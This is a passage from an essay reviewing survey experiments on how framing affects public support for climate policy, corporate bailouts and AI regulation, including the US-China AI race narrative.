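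This is a structure frame with no culprit, but people can draw opposite conclusions from it. *Message Quality and Audience Characteristics Shape Evaluation and Impact*, a study of social media posts about the climate, lists both the view that "global cooperation in mitigation efforts should be enforced" and the "free rider excuse", which is that cutting emissions will weaken our country while others take advantage. A campaigner who tells voters that every country must act may therefore convince some of them that their own country should not go first.

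### A carbon tax adopted alone or with others

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) reports an April 2019 survey of about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the UK. Half were asked to suppose that their country decides to introduce a carbon tax, and the other half that their country "and other major economies" decide to. Everyone then rated on a ten-point scale how much they approved of their own country introducing the tax. The two versions differed by only a few words, so the survey isolates the effect of other countries taking part more cleanly than most studies in this field.

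The tax had 53% approval when the country acted alone and 59% when other major economies joined in. The researchers thought people might prefer joint action because they expect it to be more likely to work. To test this, they told some people in each half that most experts expected the tax to avoid "most" of the damaging consequences of climate change, and others that most experts expected it to avoid only "a few". If expectations are the only reason for the preference, the difference should disappear among people given the same forecast.

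Bechtel and colleagues acknowledge that their results were inconsistent. As predicted, joint action added almost nothing to approval among people who read that the tax would avoid only a few of the consequences. But among those who read that it would avoid most of them, approval rose from 57% to 62% with joint action. Chance could explain the difference between the two gains, which is uncertain by about six points in each direction because each of the six groups had only about 1,000 people.

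The other explanation is that joint action made the tax seem fairer. People who read about joint action were more likely to believe that the tax would help distribute the costs of climate change fairly. They also expected more benefits for their children and grandchildren, and worried less about energy prices. However, the researchers did not vary how fair the tax was, so perhaps people who liked it for some other reason thought better of it in every way.

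A second experiment, which also included Americans, compared the effects of people's own costs and other countries' efforts on support for climate policies. Participants chose eight times between two policy packages, each with a monthly cost for households in their own country and in other major economies. Very high costs at home reduced support by 25 points when other countries paid very little, and by 21 points when they paid a great deal. People were thus somewhat more willing to pay when other countries also paid a lot, but their own costs affected support far more. People also disliked high costs abroad, although pure free-riders would have welcomed them.

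These results don't show that people refuse to go first, because the group that read about a tax in their own country was told nothing about what other countries were doing, and no one read that other countries had refused to act. A campaign about countries failing to cooperate would have to mention those refusals.

### When other countries do less

Tingley and Tomz studied how people respond to such refusals, starting with existing polls from 26 countries. In a 2009 survey of the US and 12 European countries, people chose between doing as much as possible about climate change "even if others do less" and doing only as much as other countries do. On average, 79% chose the first answer, from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement at the Copenhagen summit, while 8% wanted it to act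 only if the others reached one.

Such answers don't commit respondents to anything, and the phrase "as much as it can" specifies no price. In the 2009 survey, between 82% and 87% of people in France, Germany and the UK wanted their country to do as much as it could regardless of others, but ten years later only 53% approved of a carbon tax in their own country alone. However, Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally as people who did not.

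They then asked 708 American adults what the US should do in five situations, ranging from a large rise in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large cut. A score of 100 meant the US should make a large cut, and 0 meant it should change nothing. The average was 53 when other countries carried on as before, 64 when they made a small cut and above 70 when they made a large one. The average did not fall when other countries burned more. Some respondents wanted the US to burn more too, but about as many wanted it to make up for the others' failure.

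This is the most direct evidence that bad news about other countries does not discourage people. But every participant answered all five questions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing and may have wanted to look principled. The sample also had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, although Republicans showed the same pattern.

More than half of the participants gave the same answer in every situation, and 23% consistently followed other countries. If about a quarter of voters follow other countries in this way, a six-point rise in support when other economies join a carbon tax is about what we would expect. The two studies are therefore more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Bechtel and colleagues emphasise that other countries matter, while Tingley and Tomz emphasise that most people's views don't depend on them.

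For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer ran an experiment in late 2016 with about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the US. They randomly assigned participants to receive different information about coal use, or none. Some learned that another country or several others had been burning more coal. Participants then chose five times between two possible climate agreements.

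Chinese participants hardly responded to the news about other countries. The largest drop was among people who read that the UK was burning more coal. They were 12 percentage points less likely to choose what had been the most popular agreement. The researchers play this down because the probability was still above 75%, but the drop is twice the gain from joint action on the carbon tax, and it would be odd to call that gain important and the drop negligible.

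The bigger problem is that people had to choose one of the two agreements each time. Someone who had lost all interest in climate policy would still have picked one, probably the cheaper. The experiment can therefore show whether bad news changes which agreement people prefer, but it is a poor test of whether they still want any agreement. Americans who read that other countries were burning more coal were, if anything, less put off by high costs than those who read that others were burning less, which is not what we would expect if the bad news had discouraged them.

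The researchers also point out that using less coal cleans the air at home whatever other countries do. This gives people a selfish reason to go first. There may be no equally obvious reason in other coordination failures, such as US-China competition in AI.

### A broken promise

Tingley and Tomz also ran a randomised experiment, which suggests how people can come to see a villain in a structural problem. Participants read about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel, then used much more. Half read that the promise was informal, and half that it was made in a treaty. The treaty raised support for cutting off trade with the country from 37% to 51%, and support for criticising it publicly from 48% to 59%. Hardly anyone in either group wanted the US to respond by burning more fossil fuel itself.

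The country's emissions were the same in both versions, but the treaty made its behaviour look more like wrongdoing than ordinary self-interest, and people became keener to punish it. An agreement can also change what people want from their own government. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley (2019) reports that Americans supported emissions policies much more in scenarios where the US had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each country sets its own non-binding goals under it.

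### "Why should we, if China doesn't?"

A recent survey gives more reason to worry about the free-rider excuse, which looks fairly harmless in the experiments. Rhodes and Kulin asked 1,580 Americans about 12 kinds of argument that accept climate change but justify doing little about it (*Beyond denial*, 2026). The most influential, as described in DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (2026), was that the US has no reason to cut emissions while China builds coal plants. Only about a third of respondents agreed with it, but those who did were significantly less likely to support climate policy.

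That is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who dislikes carbon taxes because of the cost will find the argument about China convenient. In Tingley and Tomz's survey, people first heard what other countries were doing and then said what they wanted, and very few wanted to do less. The most likely explanation for both results is that existing opponents use the argument about China, but few supporters are persuaded by it.

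If so, news of what China is doing to cut emissions might leave them without that argument. Tingley and Tomz suggest publicising such efforts, because most people don't know about them. Any benefit may be temporary, though. In a related experiment, *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2024) showed Americans videos that corrected their beliefs about social norms on climate action, explained a carbon tax, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the gain faded after several months.

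Neither the carbon tax experiments nor the two studies of other countries' failures measured fatalism. The carbon tax survey came closest, since people expected more good from a joint tax than from a national one. Two of the 12 arguments in Rhodes and Kulin's survey are fatalistic, namely that any action now comes too late and that effective measures are impossible in a democracy. But that survey recorded what people already believed, and did not test whether hearing about free-riding makes them believe these arguments. In a proper test, one group would hear about the failure to cooperate, another would also hear about an agreement that could fix it, and both would report how hopeful they felt.

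### Whether free-riding is the real obstacle

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, argues that researchers have misunderstood climate politics and that it is mainly a conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. A carbon tax makes a coal mine worth less and a wind farm worth more, so their owners fight over it. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the result depends much more on which side has more power in that country than on what other countries do.

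Aklin and Mildenberger tested two predictions of the free-riding account. If the account were right, countries would make their policies depend on other countries' policies, and they would do nothing until a formal agreement limited free-riding. Their review of what governments have done supported neither prediction.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that the standard models of collective action do not make these predictions, so the test is not evidence for or against the models. A free-rider need not respond to what others do. In the payoff table, for example, neither firm has any reason to adjust to what the other does.

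A second example with invented numbers shows why free-riders might act without a treaty. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in one country. That country gains from every cut that costs less than $10 a tonne, so it makes those cuts without an agreement. The world would gain from every cut that costs less than $100 a tonne. The country free-rides by not making the cuts that cost between $10 and $100, although an observer would see it cutting emissions on its own.

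Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that the evidence in the 2020 article cannot rule out free-riding. But failing to rule it out is not evidence for it, and a theory that fits almost anything countries do is hard to test. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) emphasized the lack of evidence in the title of their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Both sides may be partly right. In a working paper, Melnick argues that climate policies abroad give some countries a reason to free-ride and others a reason to follow.

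Polls cannot settle whether inaction on climate change is a failure of countries to cooperate. Tingley and Tomz asked why governments do so little if most voters want them to act regardless of what other countries do. They suggested that interest groups may be blocking action, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect, or that leaders may be holding back to win concessions from other countries, which is closer to a failure of cooperation.

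For campaigners, the dispute is about whether the message is true. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, campaigners are wrong to tell voters that countries do too little because any country that acted first would lose out, even if saying so raises support for a treaty. The message would also help domestic opponents of climate policy, who prefer to talk about China rather than their own lobbying.

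But that would not make a villain frame correct. A miner who votes against a carbon tax to keep his job has done nothing wrong, and most people in his position would do the same. A conflict over who pays is also a structural cause, but it needs a different remedy. Compensation might win the miner over, while a treaty would not.

### Reassuring people who defend the system

Structural explanations might also put off people who like the structure. Psychologists call the tendency to see the existing social and economic system as fair and worth protecting "system justification". People who have this tendency more strongly are less inclined to act on environmental problems, and Feygina and colleagues argued in 2010 that they see environmentalism as an attack on the system. If so, presenting environmentalism as a way to protect the system should make them more willing to support it.

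Feygina and colleagues tested this on 41 students at New York University. All read a text about how much a person's wellbeing depends on their country. Some also read that being pro-environmental "allows us to protect and preserve the American way of life" and that conserving natural resources is patriotic. Students who defended the system more were less willing to act for the environment, but only if they had not read this message.

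Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. They added a group that read nothing, because the text about depending on one's country might have affected the original results. This time the patriotic message did not change the link between defending the system and intending to act, but it did make a difference to petitions. The table gives the estimated share of people willing to sign at least four of seven environmental petitions.

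| What people read | Critics of the system | Defenders of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 40% |
| Text about depending on one's country | 61% | 35% |
| The same text plus the patriotic message | 48% | 50% |

Critics here are people one standard deviation below the average on system justification, and defenders are people one standard deviation above it. The patriotic message seems to have gained defenders and lost about as many critics. This is uncertain, though, because when Kim and colleagues analysed the exact number of petitions people agreed to sign, the message had a detectable effect only on people with extremely high system justification, and only compared with those who had read the text about their country. However, critics who read the patriotic message reported weaker intentions to act than critics who read nothing (4.30 against 4.97 on a nine-point scale).

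Few participants in the study were real defenders of the system. The average system justification score was 3.77 out of 9, so even the "defenders" in the table scored only 5.37, barely above the midpoint. Nobody in either experiment read a criticism of the system. The replication weakens the case for reassuring defenders, but because of these limits it can't show whether a text that blames the system would alienate them.

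Kim and colleagues also describe a study in 63 countries that included a similar message about protecting one's way of life. The message raised support for climate policy by less than 1%, and a later analysis found the increase only among liberals. It also made conservatives try less hard in a task that measured effort to get trees planted.

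## When dislike of large companies lowers support for a policy

People who dislike large companies may turn against a policy if it gives those companies money or burdens them less than their smaller rivals, even though they seem likely to support new rules for business. Two American studies, one on corporate bailouts and one on climate regulation, suggest that this can happen.

### Bailouts and corporate conduct

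*Selfish Corporations* (Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade, 2023) surveyed 6,727 Americans in May 2020, during the debate over bailing out companies hit by the pandemic. People rated their support for corporate bailouts from 0 to 10. They also answered questions about what the 500 largest US companies do, and what they should do, on seven topics, including executive pay, tax and carbon emissions. On average, people thought that 70% of these companies give money to politicians and that only 29% should. Companies fell short of people's standards on all seven topics.

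The researchers randomly assigned half the sample to answer the questions about companies before rating bailouts and the other half to answer them afterwards. They also showed each person one of four animated videos at the start. The control video only explained terms such as "bailout". The unfavourable video added criticism of how companies behave, for example that they promote few women to top jobs. The favourable video covered the same topics but praised recent progress. The economy video added that leading economists of all political views mostly agree that bailouts will probably help the economy.

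The table compares each group with people who saw the control video and rated bailouts first. Their average rating was 5.55.

| Video | Rated bailouts first | Answered questions about companies first |
|---|---|---|
| Control | (comparison group) | −0.26 |
| Unfavourable | −0.60 | −1.10 |
| Favourable | 0.22 (not significant) | −0.76 |
| Economy | 0.41 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Just answering questions about companies lowered support for bailouts by about 0.10 SD. Across both question orders, the unfavourable video lowered support by 0.72 points (0.27 SD) and the economy video raised it by 0.32 points (0.12 SD). But the economy video drew attention to economic trade-offs and also told viewers that experts favoured bailouts.

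The paper is best known for finding that praise for companies can backfire, but this happened only when people answered questions about companies between watching the favourable video and rating bailouts. In that order, their support for bailouts was half a point lower than that of people who had watched the control video. When people rated bailouts straight after the favourable video, it did not lower their support. Averaged over both orders, the video's effect was −0.15, which was not significant (P = .118).

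Neither the unfavourable video nor the questions about companies significantly changed support for government help to small businesses. So people had not turned against public spending or business in general.

The effect of the unfavourable video was smaller a week later but still significant. In October 2020 the researchers showed either that video or the control video to 1,683 new people and asked whether they would sign a real petition for a bailout of large corporations. In the control group 42% said they would, compared with 31% of those who saw the unfavourable video. (The researchers could not check who actually signed.)

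### How a favourable message could backfire

Colonnelli and colleagues explain their results with a model of memory. In the model, someone deciding whether to support a bailout recalls a few things they have experienced or heard about, and considers for each one whether a bailout would have been a good idea. They support the bailout if most of these memories count in its favour.

Suppose a woman has 20 memories relevant to a bailout (the numbers are invented). Ten are about how companies behave. Two of these, such as a company's gift to charity, favour a bailout, and eight, such as the accounting fraud at Enron, count against it. The other ten are about the economy, and eight of those favour a bailout. If nothing steers her, each memory is equally likely to come to mind, so the chance of recalling one that favours a bailout is 10 in 20, or 50%.

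A cue, such as a question or a video, makes similar memories easier to recall:

chance of recalling a memory = weight of that memory ÷ total weight of all memories

Say that a memory matching the cue has a weight of 1. Being about the other topic halves the weight, and so does having the opposite tone.

1. **Questions about companies.** These cue a topic but no tone. The company memories keep their weight of 1 and the economic ones drop to ½. The memories in favour of a bailout now weigh 2 + 4 = 6 out of a total of 15, so the chance of recalling one falls to 40%.
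2. **The favourable video.** This cues the same topic with a favourable tone, so the eight scandals also drop to ½. The favourable memories still weigh 6, but the total is only 10.5, and the chance rises to 57%.
3. **The favourable video, then the questions.** The woman has now had two cues about companies. Suppose this cuts the weight of an economic memory to 1/16 before any reduction for tone. The favourable memories weigh 2.5 out of about 6.6, and the chance falls to 38%.

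In the last case she has hardly any economic memories left, and she knows four times as many company scandals as good deeds. The favourable tone makes each scandal harder to recall but does not offset how many there are. The researchers call this interference. A cue about the economy instead raises the chance to 60%.

The model can also produce the opposite result if tone has a stronger influence on recall, in which case the favourable video would help even when the questions followed it. The model therefore shows how praise could backfire but doesn't predict that it will. A later survey provides some direct evidence for interference. In it, 608 people watched a video and then ticked which thoughts had been on their minds. Those who saw the favourable video ticked an average of 0.62 thoughts about bad corporate behaviour, compared with 0.47 in the control group.

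A simpler explanation for part of the backfire may be that praise raises expectations. The favourable video mentioned that several companies now voluntarily cut and disclose their carbon emissions (working-paper version, Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade, 2022). People who saw it and the control group gave about the same estimate of how many companies disclose emissions, but the share that viewers thought should do so was about six points higher. On this topic, viewers became more dissatisfied because their standards rose, not because they remembered companies as worse.

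### Climate rules that large firms can afford

A bailout helps companies directly. Regulation restrains them, but it can still give large firms an advantage over small ones. Some costs of following a rule, such as legal advice, do not rise in proportion to sales, so a large firm can spread them over more revenue. It may even gain overall if the rule hurts its rivals more.

Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, tested whether support for climate rules depends on which companies bear the costs. In February 2023 they ran a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans. Two groups of 800 people read that the US was working on rules to limit companies' emissions, which might slow climate change but would also create costs. One group also read that the rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies,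 some of which might shut down, and would have fewer negative effects on large ones. The other group read the same text with heavy emitters in place of small and medium-sized companies, and low emitters in place of large ones. A control group of 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for new climate regulation on a seven-point scale.

Support was a little under half a point lower among people who read about firm size than among those who read about emitters. It was also significantly lower than in the control group, whereas the text about emitters made little difference.

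The researchers had asked beforehand how people felt about big business. The gap between the two texts was 0.57 points among people with a colder view of it and 0.31 among those with a warmer view. This difference is the evidence that dislike of large corporations increased opposition to climate action, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. It was significant only when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as party and ideology, and they could not randomly assign people's feelings about business.

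Feelings about the oil and gas industry made a clearer difference. The gap was 0.74 points among people with a colder view of the industry and 0.17 among those with a warmer view. We would expect this if people like a rule more when its costs fall on companies they dislike.

Sympathy for small firms could explain much of the main result. The text warned that small businesses might close, but did not claim that large ones would profit. Menon and colleagues cite a 2022 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans had a positive view of small businesses, compared with 46% for large ones. People who read about firm size also agreed more strongly that climate rules may harm businesses "that haven't done anything wrong", by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (0.13 SD). Even people with a warmer view of big business were less supportive after reading about firm size.

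### Restraining the villain or helping it

In the scandal experiments, stories about wrongdoing by banks and Facebook made people want stricter rules. Together with the two studies above, these results suggest that a villain frame should raise support for a policy people see as restraining the villain and lower support for one they see as helping it, because people who hear about bad behaviour want the company to end up worse off.

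Neither study tests the whole condition. Colonnelli and colleagues varied how they portrayed large companies, but their main policy helps those companies. Menon and colleagues varied who would bear the cost of a policy, but neither of their texts included an accusation of wrongdoing. A full test would vary both. Some participants would read about misconduct and others would not, and within each group, some would see a policy described as a restraint on the company while others would see the same policy described as an advantage for it.

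The climate experiment also matters for structure frames. The large firms in its text coped better because of their size, not because they had cheated. A structural explanation of how a rule works can therefore turn people against it, even if a structural explanation of the harm would have made them want a rule.

### Predictions for three AI policies

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether presenting AI rules as favouring established companies changes support for them. A 2025 University of Maryland survey gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against AI proposals, but because people read both sides, it cannot isolate the effect of any one argument. What follows is therefore prediction, with polls as a rough guide to what people already believe.

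Suppose a developer needs a licence to train the most powerful models, and the required tests and paperwork cost $5 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue could easily pay that, while a start-up with $5 million might have to close. If people hear only that the licence lets government stop a reckless company, a villain frame should raise support for it. If they also hear that only large developers can afford it, support should fall, and the villain frame should make it fall further.

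In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 43% of Americans surveyed thought that the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% thought they are mainly meant to protect the public. Yet 89% of respondents supported making companies disclose safety test results, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system.

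The questions about AI rules came before the one about the companies' motives, and they did not present the rules as the companies' own idea. Those answers therefore don't show that people would still support the rules while suspecting the companies' motives. Colonnelli and colleagues' results suggest that support might be lower if people considered those motives first.

Support may also depend on who runs the licensing system. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62% of likely US voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. It also found no significant link between trust in technology firms and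 support for AI regulation. This may be because some people who distrust the firms expect regulation to restrain them, while others expect the firms to benefit from it.

Exempting small developers, or charging them less, should protect support for licensing. But if a small developer could build a dangerous system, an exemption would let it do so without a licence, and campaigners should not hide that.

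**Public money for safety research at companies** is the closest of the three to a bailout, so a campaigner who uses a villain frame, such as describing AI companies as reckless, should expect less support for it. Many people already think AI policy serves the industry. A January 2026 poll reported in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) found that 49% thought the president was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies, while 13% thought families or workers benefited most.

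Praising the companies' safety work may not help, because it could remind people of failures or raise their expectations. But *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans, that positive messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for subsidising AI adoption and lowered support for regulation. Those messages were about the technology's effects rather than the character of the companies that make it. An appeal for safety funding should likewise do better if it explains what the research would achieve.

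Changing who gets the money should also help. The unfavourable video did not reduce support for small businesses, so safety research at universities might keep its support too. The public could also get something in return, such as shares. Verasight asked half its sample about a senator's proposal that AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, without naming the senator, and 69% supported it. But that proposal gives the companies nothing, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge an exchange.

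**Liability.** A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause clearly restrains them, so a villain frame should raise support for it. In a survey of Americans by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, 47% ranked holding AI companies legally liable for harm among the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity.

The details of a liability law could reverse the effect. Some liability laws cap the damages a company must pay, or protect it from lawsuits if it has followed an approved safety standard. If people think such a law protects the company, a story about the company's misconduct should lower their support for the law. Opponents of a strict law could also argue that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers and insurance it would require, an objection that licensing also faces.

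## AI described as a race between countries and companies

Opponents of licensing and liability also argue that strict rules would slow American AI companies while Chinese ones carry on. This argument starts from the same payoff table as the case for regulation, with the US and China in place of the two firms. If nothing can bind its rival, a country does better to hurry. Two people can accept every number in the table and still want opposite policies if only one of them thinks China would agree to limits and keep to them.

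American politicians routinely use the AI race to argue for light regulation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the US should win by innovating, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies and investors making the same argument. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

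Others use the race to argue for cooperation. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning, and that their answer is "Artificial intelligence is winning".

This second use is a structure frame, because both countries are in the same trap. The argument for speed usually becomes a villain frame that casts the rival country as the villain. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". An American company that wants fewer rules can use this frame to present itself as defending the country.

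Both uses assume that China is racing. Transformer argues that this is partly a projection. China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also calls the race narrative misleading and warns that it creates incentives that conflict with safety. But a country can compete hard without aiming at general intelligence, and one sceptic quoted by ArcaMax accepted that "the competition itself is real". He objected that politicians use it to justify policies that should be judged on their own merits, such as overriding state laws.

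### Three articles about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested both uses of the race in an early experiment, published in January 2019 in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the US and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. Three groups each also read a short article, while the control group read nothing more.

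The "stay ahead" article argued that the US government should invest much more in AI and work with technology companies on military uses. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. The "war risk" article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" article repeated that warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

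People then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it has to give up some advantages. The averages below leave out the 12% to 16% who answered "I don't know".

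| Text | More military investment | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|
| Control (arms race only) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| War risk (Musk) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Only one of the six differences from the control group was significant. People who read the war risk article were less supportive of military investment, and Zhang and Dafoe put the difference at 27%. This cannot mean 27 percentage points, because in the full breakdown of answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*, 49% of the control group and 46% of the article's readers agreed with more investment, while 14% and 20% disagreed.

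The 27% is probably a relative fall in the average score, since the averages in the table give a similar figure: a drop from 0.62 of 0.19, or about 31%. Because zero is the middle of the scale, a modest shift can look large as a percentage. The effect is about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly the same as for the bank scandal articles. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* describes it more modestly, as a slight decrease in support.

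Even that slight decrease could be due to chance. If none of the articles had any effect, at least one of six comparisons would still come out significant roughly one time in four. The common humanity article gives another reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning about the race but left support for investment unchanged. Musk's quotation may explain the difference, since it blamed the competition itself, whereas Hawking's was about AI in general and ended hopefully. People may also have been responding to Musk himself. He has since founded an AI company and become a much more partisan figure, so the same article might have a different effect today.

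None of the articles detectably changed support for cooperation. The war risk article raised it by 0.06, but the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.2. So the experiment gives some evidence that describing the race as a danger makes people less eager to compete, but almost none that it makes them more supportive of an agreement with the rival. The stay ahead article did not seem to raise support for military investment, which was, if anything, slightly lower among its readers than in the control group.

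Because the control group had also read that a race was beginning, the experiment compares different conclusions people might draw from a race. It cannot show the effect of hearing about the race for the first time. It also had no question about regulating companies at home.

Many people saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment. About half the control group agreed with each, and across the whole sample the correlation between the answers was only −0.05. Zhang and Dafoe report that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment, but with so weak a correlation, the overlap should have been closer to half. They suggest that people writing messages about the race need to explain that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Among those who read the war risk article, the correlation was −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe take this as a sign that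 these readers saw more of a conflict, but with fewer than 500 people per group, the change could easily be chance.

People may also have doubted that China would cooperate. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the two countries were to work together on five problems. The average estimate ranged from 40% for preventing abusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values. These answers are the survey's closest measure of fatalism, but the published figures combine all four groups, so they do not show whether any article made people more or less hopeful.

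In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning group, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Conservative men raised similar doubts about China in Engagious' focus groups (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Most people wanted their own country to act on climate change regardless of what others did, but a country that cuts its emissions alone at least gets cleaner air.

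### Why Americans want both the lead and the rules

Recent surveys seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning the AI race, but most of the disagreement disappears when their questions are compared. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that the public agrees with the White House that the country must win the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found weaker support. Respondents put safety first in a Gallup survey, described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and in a Change Research poll, described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026).

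| Survey | Question | Cost mentioned | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | None | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is US leadership in AI? | None | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| Vigers and Lall | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | None | 79% important |
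| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible? | Slower development, or fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop fast |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or the US lead? | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |

Pew's 43% excludes people who said leadership was somewhat important, while RAND's 72% includes everyone above the midpoint of its scale. Adding the "somewhat important" answers brings Pew's total to 77%, close to the results of the other two surveys.

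Leadership and safety both get large majorities because people can support both when a question doesn't make them choose. Someone who would rate leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 is counted in RAND's 72% but would still choose the rules if forced to pick. Such people are common in Gallup's figures, where 79% want the US to be ahead and 80% would keep the rules even if development slows, so at least 59% must have given both answers.

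The trade-off questions also involve different sacrifices. Gallup mentioned slower development but not China, and a country can slow down and still be ahead, so the 80% is weak evidence that Americans would accept losing the race. Change Research tested this better by telling 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might give China the lead. Most still chose the rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. But the question presented China's lead only as a possibility, while an opponent of regulation would tell voters it was certain.

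A year earlier, a majority in another Change Research survey had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. So a politician who campaigns on beating China and one who campaigns on safety rules can both cite accurate polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one more poll in which safety came out ahead, though a coalition of artists who want AI regulated paid for it.

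RAND's survey also suggests that worry about China is only partly about AI. People more familiar with AI thought US leadership was more important, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead than anyone else. RAND attributes this worry to people's wider views of China as a competitor. If so, a message that makes China the villain draws on an existing attitude, and correcting people's beliefs about Chinese AI may not weaken it much. Some of those beliefs do look mistaken, or at least surprising. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the US was.

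The audience for a message about beating China also varies by party and age. Leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30.

A poll by America's New Majority Project offers limited evidence of how persuasive the argument for speed is. After people considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. The poll had no control group, and people who hear the same question twice with a warning in between can guess what answer the pollster wants.

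Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters unattributed quotations from public figures. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that the US must help its companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way", and 35% of voters agreed while 21% disagreed. More voters, 44%, agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and serves "a rich and powerful elite". Blaming a villain at home was thus somewhat more popular than calling for a win over a rival abroad, but voters can agree with a quotation without it having changed their minds.

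Joint limits are popular too, at least for weapons. In the University of Maryland survey, people heard arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies who kept such weapons could gain an advantage. Afterwards, 74% wanted the US to work towards the treaty, down from 81% in 2024, with hardly any difference between the parties. In the seven-country experiment *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people preferred international rules to national ones. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, the UK and the US, so the public in both main competitors wants rules.

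### Talks between the US and China

All these surveys came before September 2026, so respondents still had to imagine a joint limit on AI. That month, after a three-day summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House now calls the technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

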